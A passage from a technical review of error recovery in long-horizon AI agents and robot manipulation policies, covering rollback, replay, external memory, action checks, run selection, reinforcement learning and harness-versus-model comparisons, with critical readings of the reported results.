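1. An agent completes a task, and the researchers replay its recorded actions three times. They keep only runs that succeed every time, which removes about a third of the candidate cases.
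2. They return to a point in the middle of the run and instruct the agent to go astray, usually for one or five steps.
3. The agent, or a separate recovery policy built on the same model, gets a limited number of steps to return.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions and check whether the task still succeeds. The restored screen must also closely match the original.

In implicit recovery, the agent continues with its usual instructions. In explicit recovery, it receives a picture of the target state and an instruction to return to it. The success rate was on average 17.86 percentage points higher with explicit recovery across Linux and Windows tasks. Bang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models have a latent ability to go back that ordinary task instructions don't bring out.

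Agents may fix more of their errors than the low implicit rates suggest. An agent that has typed a wrong figure may correct it and go on to the next field. It has then passed the target state, and replaying the old actions from there could spoil the form. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's implicit rate fell from 27.0% with at most two steps to 6.4% with at most ten. The evidence is clearer for EvoCUA-32B, a model trained heavily on completed tasks. Even with explicit instructions, it restored at most 4.4% of the one-step cases on OSWorld in any setting tested, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B restored 27 to 32%. EvoCUA notices its own errors about as often as the other models in CUA-Recovery, so its low rate doesn't seem to come from failing to notice them.

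In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated how much perfect restoration would help. They took 83 of EvoCUA's failed runs, rebuilt an earlier state by replay, and let the agent try again up to five times. The agent succeeded more often from any of three kinds of intermediate point, including one chosen at random before the error, than when it started over. This advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

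The effects were much smaller in complete runs that used the agents' own, imperfect recovery. A larger model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked for an error after every step and chose the point to return to. The recovery policy then had ten steps to reach that point.

| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 |
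| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |

Bang and colleagues interpret this as a gain for models that recover well and a loss for those that recover badly. The table alone can't establish either, because each setting had only two runs and the spreads overlap in every row. The best result came from a separate set of three runs, where Qwen3.5-9B rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when the recovery policy received the history up to the target state. Restoration may account for only part of that gain, because recovery steps did not count toward the agent's 50-step limit and the error detector was a stronger model than the agent.

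There is still good reason to expect weak recovery to cause harm. After each recovery attempt, the harness cut the history back to the target state and told the agent that the environment had been restored. If the attempt had failed, the agent's history no longer matched the screen, the same mismatch that lowered success in the experiments of Pakhomov and colleagues. After one incomplete restoration, a terminal window covered a document, and the agent scrolled for a font as if the font menu were still open.

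### Actions that no rollback can reverse

Three methods of rollback do not rely on the model's skill at going back. All of them fail once a message or payment has left the machine:

- A reset restores the agent's own computer. The recipient still has the message, and the bank still has the payment.
- Replay resets the computer and repeats the earlier actions up to the chosen step. If one of them was a payment, replay pays again.
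- The browser's back button displays an earlier page and leaves the server's records as they are. An agent that finds the filled-in form in front of it may submit it a second time.

Resets and replay have other limits even when nothing irreversible has happened. Nobody can reset a production website for one user. Replay also takes longer as a run goes on. With the ten-second wait that Bang and colleagues allowed after each action, repeating 150 actions takes 25 minutes. Hu and colleagues made replay reliable by switching off automatic updates and notifications, which an ordinary user would want to keep.

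After an irreversible error, an agent can only compensate, for example by asking for a refund or sending a correction to someone who has already read the first message. ReTrace's criterion could miss such damage because its replay test checks only whether the original task succeeds. If an agent emailed the wrong colleague and then restored the draft exactly, replaying the remaining actions would still count as a success unless the scoring program checked for stray emails.

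The practical response is to delay such actions and check them first. An expense-claim agent can save a draft, compare it with the receipts, and submit it only at the end. Most errors then stay reversible for most of the run, although some tasks require sending a message early, such as asking a colleague for a missing receipt.

### Keeping task state outside the context

*UI-Copilot* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the record of progress from the details that a later step may need. At every step, the phone agent writes its reasoning, an action and a short summary. Only the actions and summaries stay in the context. The full reasoning, including observed values such as a price, goes into a file. When the agent needs a value, it calls a second, smaller model that searches the file. The smaller model also writes short programs for arithmetic.

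The main test is MemGUI-Bench, where tasks take 36 steps on average and about 70% of them depend on remembering something. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 16.4% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 3.9% for its base model and 6.2% for the best competing model of that size. Several systems that use the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning did better, and the best of them, M3A, completed 32.8%. The smaller agent completed none of the tasks that span four apps at its first attempt.

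An ablation, which removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter, tested the trained agent's two helper functions, search and calculation, on 55 selected tasks. Without either function, the agent completed 10.9% of the tasks, no better than when all the reasoning was kept in the context. It completed about 20% with one function and 36.4% with both, or 20 tasks instead of 6. Shortening the context therefore helped on these tasks only when the agent could also retrieve what had been removed. On a set of AndroidWorld tasks, which depend less on memory, the two functions made almost no difference (65.0% and 66.7%).

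The agent called its helper in about 13% of steps on the memory tasks. A version that called it at every step needed 33 steps per task instead of 19, counting helper calls, and completed fewer tasks (25.5%).

In the expense claim, such a file would keep the hotel amount available after the receipt had left the context. But the file would also preserve any misreading. If the model misread 184.50 as 148.50 at step 8, the search at step 30 would return 148.50, so the agent still needs to check the receipt again before it submits the claim.

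### Checking actions before and after execution

A check before execution is the only run-time measure that can stop a wrong payment. In the earlier recovery model, irreversible errors limited success over 300 steps to 74%. A check that catches half of these errors raises the limit to 86%.

In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.8 billion parameters) to stand between an agent and its environment. The model condenses the history that the agent receives. It also reviews every proposed action and passes it on unless it can cite evidence from the run against it. Each rejection must also include the concern and a suggested alternative.

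They tested the controller on command-line and programming tasks, not graphical interfaces. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's success rate from 30.3% to 33.7% compared with the benchmark's standard harness. GPT-5.4 stayed at 53.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from 64.0% to 65.2%, a difference of one task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Qwen's rate fell from 61.6% to 60.2%.

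GPT-5.4 read about 1.0 million tokens per task instead of 9.4 million, a much larger difference than any change in success. The lower figure excludes the tokens the controller reads, although a model of that size takes little compute to run. These results also combine the condensed history with the action check, so they don't isolate the check's effect.

Most actions are right, so even a check with a low false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If an agent takes 300 steps with a 1% error rate, a detector that flags 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones raises about 2.4 correct alarms and 15 false ones. If an alarm only makes the agent reconsider before acting, the false ones add about 15 model calls. If every alarm triggers a rollback that goes wrong 30% of the time, the false alarms create about 4.5 new errors, while the correct ones repair 1.7. Rollback then creates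 more errors than it repairs unless the detector flags fewer than about 2% of right actions. This may be why EvoCUA's results got worse as Bang and colleagues allowed more recovery attempts.

Hu and colleagues tested a language-model judge that checks the result at the end of a task, comparing its verdicts with those of human judges on 80 tasks. The model approved none of the 60 tasks that the human judges had failed, but it rejected 5 of the 20 they had passed, a false-alarm rate of 25%. It had a written list of requirements for every task, which a user who types a one-sentence request doesn't provide.

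A check also needs the right evidence. Strong agents often work through the command line and leave few screenshots, so a judge that relies on screenshots will reject correct work. Hu and colleagues also gave their judge the terminal output and action logs. GPT-5.5 then scored 85.0% on MyPCBench, compared with its official score of 45.1%, though part of the increase must come from counting the best of three runs.

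### Choosing among several runs

If runs of the same task differ, a developer can start several and keep the best. This can raise the success rate by at most the gap between success on the first attempt and success on any attempt. On MemGUI-Bench, that gap is small for the phone agent with external memory, whose success rate was 16.4% with one attempt and 20.3% with three. Agent-S2, which plans with Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 27.3% to 49.2%, but it could carry memories from one attempt to the next, so its three attempts were not separate runs of the same system.

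If runs were independent, the gains would be much larger. With a 40% chance of success on each run, at least one of three runs would succeed 78% of the time. But repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, as METR's data showed. If an agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest, extra runs won't complete any more tasks.

The selector then has to recognise a successful run. If it never approves a failed run but rejects 25% of successful ones, three independent runs yield an approved success in 66% of tasks instead of 78%. The 25% comes from the comparison with human judges. That comparison scored whole tasks, so the rate for single runs could differ.

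Hu and colleagues estimate that a MyPCBench run by a leading model costs about $1.41 and that judging it costs about $0.65. Three judged runs therefore cost about $6.20, more than four times as much as one run without a judge.

Parallel runs also need separate copies of the software. Three agents working on one live account could submit three expense claims before anyone chose among them. The safest approach is therefore to stop every run at a draft and submit only the chosen one.

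### Reinforcement learning over many steps

Reinforcement learning has the model act, scores what it does, and makes higher-scoring actions more likely. A model that learns this way, instead of only copying demonstrations, can practise in situations that its own behaviour creates, and an early action can earn credit for a later result. A common way to assign this credit is to add up future rewards at a discount:

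R(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The median delay before a consequence in CUA-Recovery is 17 steps. If γ is 0.9, a consequence 17 steps later counts for 17% of its value. If γ is 0.99, it counts for 84%, but the total also includes more of the noise from the steps in between.

Lu and colleagues trained their phone agent in this way and varied the history that it received. They measured complete task success on 1,536 tasks:

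| Training | Task success |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Copying demonstrations | 10.1% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning with the expert's histories | 10.2% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning with the model's own histories | 16.1% |

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference until the model practised with summaries it had written itself, as imitation-learning theory would lead one to expect.

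The training was only partly online. The reward depended on whether the model's action matched the one a person had recorded, so a different but equally good route received a lower reward. Training on live software can reward any route that reaches the goal, but it requires a reliable way to recognise success and software in which a learner can safely make thousands of mistakes.

Such training can become unstable because of how it compares attempts. The model tries a task eight times, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts score 0 and one scores 1, the best attempt gets an adjusted score of 2.65. It also gets 2.65 if it scores 0.51 and the others score 0.50. Dividing by a small standard deviation lets a trivial difference in scores change the model as much as a large one.

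On long tasks, the more common problem is that every attempt in a group gets the same score. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and the agent learns nothing from a reward for final success. Lu and colleagues partly address both problems. They reward every step, which makes identical scores less likely, and sample new attempts when a group's scores vary too little. They also add two terms that limit how far one update can change the model.

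### Does stability belong to the model or the harness?

Zhang and colleagues hold that recovery is a property of the harness. They tested the broader claim that, among models of similar ability, the harness affects results more than the choice of model. They ran three models with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or context compression. The improved one added compression and retries. The full one also checked every step, watched for loops, validated outputs and could roll back to any of the last ten saved states.

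| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in a different harness, and by 2.5 to 5 points when a different model ran in the same harness. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. The measures most closely related to stability, those added in the full harness, raised scores by 1.5 to 9 points, depending on the model.

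The study's design contributes to this ratio. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public ranking, which keeps the differences between models small, and their minimal harness lacks features that most working systems have. They also count six reversals in the ranking of models, but some of these reflect a difference of only half a percentage point, or one run in 200.

Outside results also support the view that the harness affects performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. In ReTrace, explicit recovery instructions also produced a gain without changing the models' weights.

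HarnessBridge's own results offer evidence that the model matters more than the harness. With the standard harness, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 18.0% for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the new controller changed success by at most 4.5 points for any of the five commercial models. These models differ greatly in size, so this comparison favours the model as much as the other comparison favours the harness. The harness mattered more for weaker models. Wang and colleagues found a 15.6-point gap between the best and worst harness for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified.

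The experiment on repaired runs is more telling. Hu and colleagues changed only the model's weights, and its awareness of inherited errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. This result contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who maintain that a better model makes fewer errors but does not respond to them any better. The finding that thinking models did not self-condition on the running-sum task also contradicts their claim.

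ReTrace compared four models with and without recovery, which is the closest thing to a test of model and harness together on interface tasks. The models' success rates differed by up to 53 points, while adding recovery changed each rate by less than 4 points, raising two and lowering two. These models perform far too differently to test the claim about similar models, which nobody seems to have tested on long interface tasks.

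## Tests of stability measures for robot manipulation

Robots drift in many of the same ways as interface agents, but a real kitchen can't be restored to a saved state, and an arm keeps moving while software decides what to do. Movement corrections must arrive within a fraction of a second. A robot can stand still for a few seconds while a language model revises a plan, and a developer can spend days retraining a policy between runs. Researchers have tested stability measures at each of these timescales.

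### Smooth movement and slow reaction

Action chunks let a slow network control a fast robot arm. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) calls the length of a chunk the prediction horizon (H) and the number of actions the robot carries out from it the execution horizon (s), which is often about half of H.

The choice of s is a compromise between quick reactions and smooth motion. If s is large and a cup slides sideways, the arm keeps reaching for the old position until the chunk runs out. A small s shortens this delay, but the arm jerks when the robot switches often between plans that may conflict, such as one that goes over an obstacle and another that goes under it.

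The chunking theorem of Zhang and colleagues is a reason not to make s too small, because a stable system shrinks errors while the policy isn't reacting to them. They also mention that chunks can keep a robot from stalling where the demonstrators paused. A policy that copies a pause one movement at a time may keep receiving the same image and never start again, but a chunk can include the end of the pause.

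Both plans also arrive late, because the model takes time to compute them. According to Black and colleagues, the VLA π0 takes 46 milliseconds to process its input before it starts generating a movement, and a good wired connection adds 13 milliseconds. A speed-optimised version of the larger OpenVLA took 321 milliseconds, or 16 control steps at 50 commands a second. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls a delay shorter than one control step "practically unattainable", and *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that delays will grow as models get larger and more of them run on remote computers.

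A robot can stop and wait for each new chunk. Much earlier work does this by default, but it slows the robot down and introduces another distribution shift, because the stop-start motion differs from the demonstrations. Computing the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one avoids the wait, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. Averaging the two chunks doesn't solve this, because if one goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, the average may hit it.

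### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk fit the one in progress. Suppose a chunk has 16 movements, the delay is four control steps, and the robot starts computing a new chunk every five steps:

- The robot will carry out the next four movements of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the method fixes ("freezes") them.
- The old chunk also contains seven later movements. The new chunk should resemble these but may change them in response to the latest image.
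- The last five movements lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the network generates them freely.

The network produces a chunk by refining random noise into movements in several small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished chunk and nudges it towards the old one. In this example, the nudge has full weight for the four frozen movements, falls from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven, and is zero for the last five. The method works with existing policies of this type without retraining.

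Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with fast movement and on six tasks with a real two-armed robot controlled by π0.5. With the method, the real robot made the same movements 20% faster than it did with pauses, and it could light a match despite a delay of more than 300 milliseconds. All three researchers work at Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0.5. They built new simulated tasks because objects in the standard benchmarks mostly stay still until the robot touches them, so reacting slowly does little to hurt performance. This also limits what results on LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks, can show about speed.

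The method removes the jerk, but the robot still reacts late. For example, a robot might use chunks of 50 movements (one second), with a new observation every 25 control steps and a delay of 15 steps. If the cup moves just after an observation, the robot takes 25 steps to reach the next one and 15 to compute a response, or 0.8 seconds. Even if the cup moves just before an observation, the response takes 0.3 seconds. The method also requires the delay to be at most half the prediction horizon.

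*PACT-VLA* (2026) uses the images that arrive during the delay to choose between complete candidate chunks just before the robot commits to one. It reports gains in simulation and on real robots, and further gains when combined with other methods for handling delay. Choosing this way should help if one of the candidates suits the cup's new position, but it cannot create a movement that no candidate contains.

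### Using force to notice a failed grasp

Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, suggest two reasons why a robot that has missed a cup often carries on with an empty gripper. First, the demonstrations contain too few second attempts. Second, a raised arm is nearly always holding an object in successful demonstrations, so the policy may treat the arm's posture as evidence that the grasp worked.

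FoRe measures the force at the gripper, after correcting for the arm's own acceleration. It uses one policy for approaching and grasping, another for carrying and placing, and a third for retries. A fixed rule switches between them:

- From grasping to carrying, when the grasp command is on and the force rises above a threshold.
- From carrying to retrying, when the grasp command is still on but the force has fallen below the threshold.
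- From retrying back to carrying, when the force returns.
- From carrying back to grasping, after an intended release.

The retry policy begins as a copy of the grasping policy and then improves by reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues put the arm in a pose from the start of a carrying movement but leave the object on the table, which recreates the moment after a missed grasp. The policy makes several attempts from this state. An attempt scores 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a test lift and 0 otherwise, and the training favours attempts that score above the group's average.

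The real-robot tests used an industrial arm with a suction gripper and included 40 trials each of simple, cluttered and long tasks. Overall success rose from 26.7% to 51.7% for a small model called VLA-Adapter and from 48.3% to 70.0% for π0.5. These gains are too large to attribute to chance. On the long tasks, such as stacking several sheets in order, π0.5 went from 17 successes in 40 to 24, a less certain improvement.

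In simulated ablations on suction tasks adapted from LIBERO, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 69.2% of trials. Using separate policies with force-based switching but no retries raised this to 76.2%. Adding retries with the ordinary grasping policy raised it to 82.4%, and using the specially trained retry policy instead raised it to 87.6%. More than a third of the total gain therefore came without retries. Success was only 74.3% when the system switched policies based on the grasp command alone. It reached only 80.1% when switching was based on force alone, because the robot then could not tell a dropped object from one it had meant to release.

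FoRe depends on the gripper touching something, a limit that Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the gripper closes beside the cup every time, the force never rises and the system has no signal to act on. Force also cannot identify the object, so a robot that picked up the wrong cup would pass the test. Someone has to set the force threshold by hand for each robot, and a very light object might produce a force too close to the background noise.

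### Learning from the robot's own failures

Xiao and colleagues collect failures first and then train the policy to correct similar ones. Their system, CARE, begins with about 100 ordinary runs of a task. For each stage of the task, it fits a probability distribution to the position and rotation errors in the failed grasps and placements, then samples new errors from that distribution. A motion planner in simulation, or a person guiding the real arms, then demonstrates a short correction from each resulting state.

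The idea is close to DAgger's, but each correction ends as soon as the robot has restored the grasp or placement, so it takes less work to collect than a full demonstration. With the same number of corrections, drawing errors from real failures also gave higher average success on five simulated tasks than drawing them evenly from the same range: 56.6% instead of 44.4% for π0, and 24.6% instead of 15.8% for a related model, π0-FAST. This does not contradict the theorem on noisy demonstrations, which concerns noise in the expert's commands. The evenly drawn errors in CARE came from displacing grippers and objects directly, so many may have been ones the policy would never make.

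At run time, the language model GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages once at the start and writes an ordinary instruction and some corrective ones for each stage. A separate program estimates the 3D positions of the gripper, object and target, mainly when the gripper closes or opens. If something is out of place, the program gives the VLA a corrective instruction, such as to grasp the object again.

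The two parts work much better together than apart, as these average success rates on five simulated tasks show:

| Version | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Run-time checks only | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrective training only | 40.8% | 20.8% |
| Both | 54.8% | 31.6% |

For π0, the separate gains add up to 13.4 points, but the combined gain is 23.2. This makes sense because an instruction to regrasp is of little use to a policy that hasn't been trained to do it, and even a trained policy needs a signal for when to regrasp. Versions without corrective training received an equal number of extra ordinary demonstrations, so the gain doesn't come from more data.

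On four tasks with two real SO-101 arms, π0's average success rate rose from 30.8% to 50.0% over 100 trials per task, and π0-FAST's rose from 18.8% to 31.3%. FailSafe, an earlier recovery method that Xiao and colleagues reproduced on the same arms, reached 36.3% with π0 and 24.0% with π0-FAST. On the hardest task, stacking two cubes, π0's success rate rose from 2% to 14%.

In the simulated tests that start from a failed state, the run-time checks raised π0's recovery rate by 18.4 points after small problems but by only 5.4 points after larger ones, such as a tipped or dropped object. One task, lifting a pot, accounted for more than half of the 18.4-point gain.

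The 3D monitor also avoids some of the problems that false alarms cause in interface agents. It made the right decision in 93.8% of cases and took 0.24 seconds, compared with 71.4% and 3.40 seconds for a monitor based on GPT-4.1. It also checks only at a few important moments, which limits the number of errors in a run. At an error rate of 6.2%, a run with ten checks would have about 0.6 wrong decisions, compared with about 19 if the monitor checked at each of 300 steps. Its accuracy was lower, at 86%, on one of the real tasks, which involved passing toys between the arms.

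### A learned manager for a fixed policy

Both FoRe and CARE train the policy that moves the arm. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, leave it unchanged and train a small network to manage it. Every five control steps, this manager chooses one of four options:

- Execute: let the policy continue.
- Retry: move the arm back to the best state of the last 15 control steps.
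- Repair: move the arm back to the best state of the last 30 in which it was touching nothing.
- Reset: end the attempt and start the task again.

The manager receives two scores for how well the run is going, along with the arm's recent positions and commands, but no camera images. The local score measures whether the arm moves smoothly and as far as its commands should move it, so it falls if the arm is stuck. The global score compares recent movements with those at the same stage of 50 successful runs, so it falls if the arm moves smoothly towards the wrong place.

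During training, the reward is 1 point for success and −1 for failure. A retry subtracts 0.1 points, a repair 0.3 and a reset 0.5, with a small penalty for time. Leaving time aside, a retry is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, and a repair if the increase is more than 15. These penalties make the manager less likely to interrupt runs that are going well.

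The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks. In the disturbed runs, the researchers replaced five consecutive movements with random ones. They counted every reset as a failure.

| Policy | Normal, without manager | Normal, with manager | Disturbed, without manager | Disturbed, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 54.0% | 74.5% | 33.4% | 67.6% |
| Diffusion Policy | 50.5% | 72.4% | 30.5% | 60.5% |
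| π0 | 81.0% | 90.6% | 33.8% | 79.5% |
| π0.5 | 92.4% | 95.2% | 40.2% | 87.2% |

The manager raised success by an average of 13.7 points in normal runs and 39.2 in disturbed ones, but made successful runs 5 to 15% longer. On the shorter LIBERO suites, where π0 and π0.5 already succeeded more than 96% of the time, it made little difference and sometimes lowered success by less than a point.

The disturbance suits this method unusually well because random commands mainly put the arm in the wrong place, which moving the arm back corrects. Pushing the cup to another part of the table would be a harder test. Researchers must also train the manager separately for each task, for up to a million decisions, and have so far done so only in simulation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues say that it has limited ability to recover from severe problems.

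### Memory and checking over a whole task

A robot can carry out every movement well and still try to put away a cup that is already in the cupboard. Zeng and colleagues' system, HELM, addresses such errors with a memory, a check before each action and a way to return to an earlier point in the task. Like the learned manager, it leaves the underlying VLA unchanged.

The memory stores an image and a short record whenever the robot finishes a subgoal or detects a failure, and otherwise every 20 steps. At each step, HELM retrieves the three records whose images most resemble the current view and adds them to the instruction as text. A small network, the verifier, then estimates the chance that the proposed action will lead to a failure within five steps. If the estimate exceeds 65%, the robot doesn't carry out the action. Instead, HELM retrieves the latest good record and instructs the VLA to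 return to the state in that record. After three such attempts, the task counts as failed.

Zeng and colleagues tested HELM on 500 runs of LIBERO-Long. In a separate test, they moved an object up to 5 centimetres or switched the gripper between open and closed in the middle of a run, then measured how often the robot recovered.

| Version | Task success | Recovery after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
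| OpenVLA alone | 58.4% | 12.3% |
| OpenVLA with four times the context | 63.8% | 14.7% |
| OpenVLA with a correct list of finished subgoals | 72.4% | 28.5% |
| HELM without memory | 70.3% | 38.4% |
| HELM without the verifier | 73.1% | 41.7% |
| HELM without rollback | 75.2% | 23.1% |
| Complete HELM | 81.5% | 54.2% |

Quadrupling the context added only 5.4 points, and then doubling it added another 1.3. A correct list of finished subgoals added 14. The policy seems to benefit more from a short statement of what is done than from extra images that might contain the same information. However, the simulator supplied the list, and a real robot would need a reliable way to produce it.

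HELM did worse when it retrieved records at random (64.3% success) than when it had no memory (70.3%). Irrelevant text also caused errors in the ledger experiments with Qwen3-8B. Retrieving the most recent records gave 71.4% success, so nearly all of the benefit of memory depended on choosing records that resembled the current scene.

In Zeng and colleagues' results, the verifier provides most of its benefit without access to the memory. Removing the verifier lowers success by 8.4 points, while removing only its access to the memory lowers success by 2.3. This contradicts their claim that the verifier works well only with that access. Another problem is that the shares for memory, checking and recovery failures add up to exactly 100%, although Zeng and colleagues say that 18% of the failed runs had more than one type of failure.

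The verifier is a learned estimate, so unlike a safety filter based on known geometry, it cannot guarantee that an approved action is safe. It needs about 50,000 steps of training data for each environment, so OpenVLA fine-tuned on the same number of steps is a fairer baseline for the whole system than OpenVLA alone. The fine-tuned version had a 69.3% success rate, which reduces HELM's advantage from 23.1 to 12.2 percentage points. All tests were in simulation.

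### What rollback can mean for a robot

On a real robot, rollback means something much weaker than restoring every file or resetting a simulator.

The learned manager moves only the arm. This is enough if the gripper missed the cup and the cup hasn't moved, because the arm returns to a familiar posture and tries again. But if the cup fell over, it stays on its side. The manager also opens the gripper on the way back, so the robot drops anything it is holding. A retry while the robot is carrying a full cup could therefore cause a worse accident than the one it was meant to correct.

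HELM instructs the VLA to recreate an earlier scene, which may require it to put objects back. This is a new manipulation task that can also fail, and it may undo useful work.

A robot can instead continue from the current state, as the simulated robot did after it dropped the beetroot. Zeng and colleagues tested this "forward recovery" by having HELM write a new plan from the disturbed state. Task success was 76.3%, compared with 81.5% with rollback, and recovery after a disturbance was 38.7%, compared with 54.2% with rollback. They still call forward recovery the practical choice for real robots, because rollback assumes that actions can be reversed.

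This seems right, and the simulated comparison probably overstates the benefit of rollback. The benchmark includes nothing as hard to undo as a broken glass or spilled milk, and a disturbance of 5 centimetres is easy to reverse. A sensible controller would move the arm back when only the arm is out of place, and replan when an object is. It would also need to update its record, to avoid the mismatch that misled interface agents after an incomplete restoration.

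### Storing and enforcing a plan

A robot that uses a language model as its planner can drift by losing track of its plan. In *Bridging Thought and Action*, Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026) had a language model operate a mobile robot through tools for tasks such as describing an image, following a person and driving to a goal. Open models often repeated actions or got stuck in loops.

MetaTool makes the model write an ordered list of tool calls before it acts. The list stays in the context for the whole task, along with the result of each call. At each step, the software allows only the tool that the plan names, unless the system has started to replan. Without this restriction, the model could ignore the plan even though it is in the context.

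In the hardest task, a person leads the robot to an area with a red shelf and tells it to remember the place. After some unrelated requests, the person asks the robot to lead the way back. Each model made 20 attempts in simulated buildings with each version of the software:

| Successes out of 20 | Prompt only | Plan written but not stored | Stored plan | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
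| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Because there were so few attempts, Mahmud and colleagues describe the differences as indicative trends, not statistically significant results. Across all four models, successes out of 80 attempts rose from 35 with a prompt only to 43 with a written plan, 45 with a stored plan and 54 with an enforced one. The rise from 35 to 54 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 45 to 54 when the stored plan was enforced could be. Enforcement made no difference for GPT-4o and the most difference for the two GPT-OSS models, which suggests that it mainly helps models that have difficulty keeping to a plan by themselves.

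Mahmud and colleagues also ran 40 trials on a real robot, using GPT-OSS-120B and an easier task in which the robot had to work out which room a person meant and lead them there. Enforcement raised the number of successes from 23 to 30. The share of repeated tool calls fell from 19.0% to 6.1%, and the share of failed or invalid calls from 21.7% to 8.1%. Fewer loops are expected when the software forbids them, so the success rate is the better test, but a gain of seven successes in 40 trials is still uncertain.

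### The cost of enforcing a wrong plan

Wrong plans remained the largest problem in the hardware trials. With enforcement, ten of the 40 trials failed, and the paper lists an incorrect or invented plan in ten failed trials, which implies that every failure involved one. Without enforcement, the number was 17. Enforcement can keep a robot following its plan, whether the plan is good or bad.

An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a robot with a good plan succeeds 90% of the time if the software enforces the plan and 70% if it doesn't. With a bad plan, the robot never succeeds under enforcement, but without enforcement it succeeds 30% of the time by departing from the plan. If 80% of plans are good, enforcement raises overall success from 62% to 72%. If only half are good, enforcement lowers it from 50% to 45%. Enforcement makes no difference to overall success when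 60% of plans are good.

A plan can also become wrong after the robot has started, for example if someone closes a door or moves the red shelf. A plan that contains only driving commands would then prevent the robot from using its camera tool to look for another way. If the system replans too easily, the model can drift as before, but if it replans too rarely, the robot keeps following a plan that no longer fits the building. Mahmud and colleagues didn't separately test what triggers replanning.

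Some tools should probably be exempt from the rule. Read literally, the rule would let the model use the robot's emergency stop tool only when the plan called for a stop at that step. A looser rule could always allow the robot to stop, look or ask a person, and restrict only the actions that change something.

### Learning from experience and human corrections

Developers can also use failed runs to improve the policy itself. Physical Intelligence has published the most prominent example, the VLA π*0.6, which Amin and colleagues trained with a method called RECAP. The method has three stages, which developers can repeat:

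1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A person can take control during an attempt to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with a label stating whether each action did better or worse than the value function expected. In use, the robot asks the policy for the better kind of action.

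When a task runs for 3,000 control steps, a label of "failure" at the end doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. The value function helps locate the error by estimating how many steps remain. Suppose the estimate is 400 steps before the robot makes a 50-step movement and 300 afterward. The robot is 50 steps ahead of the first estimate, so the movement gets a good label. If the robot instead drops the cup and the estimate rises to 500, it is 150 steps behind, and the actions that led to the drop get a bad label.

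The human corrections come from a variant of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over, instead of labelling every state the robot reaches. The policy also learns from its own successful recoveries. Bad actions stay in the training data, marked as bad, so the policy can learn how good and poor attempts differ.

The results are the company's own claims. It says the method more than doubled tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. It also says the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

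The long runs are impressive but provide weaker evidence than one might expect from their length. Even if nobody had to help during the 13 hours of espresso making, and the company had not picked its best day, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about one every four hours. For the two hours of laundry, it could be as high as one every 40 minutes.

Hours of operation also don't measure the length of a task. A robot that makes espresso all day makes many separate drinks, and a bad one need not affect the next unless it leaves a mess. The runs show that the robot can repeat a task of a few minutes many times, not that it can complete one task with hundreds of dependent steps. The company also trained π*0.6 further on each task before testing it.

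In this kind of training, people have to judge outcomes and sometimes take over. Xiao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on real robots may also require someone to reset the scene between attempts.
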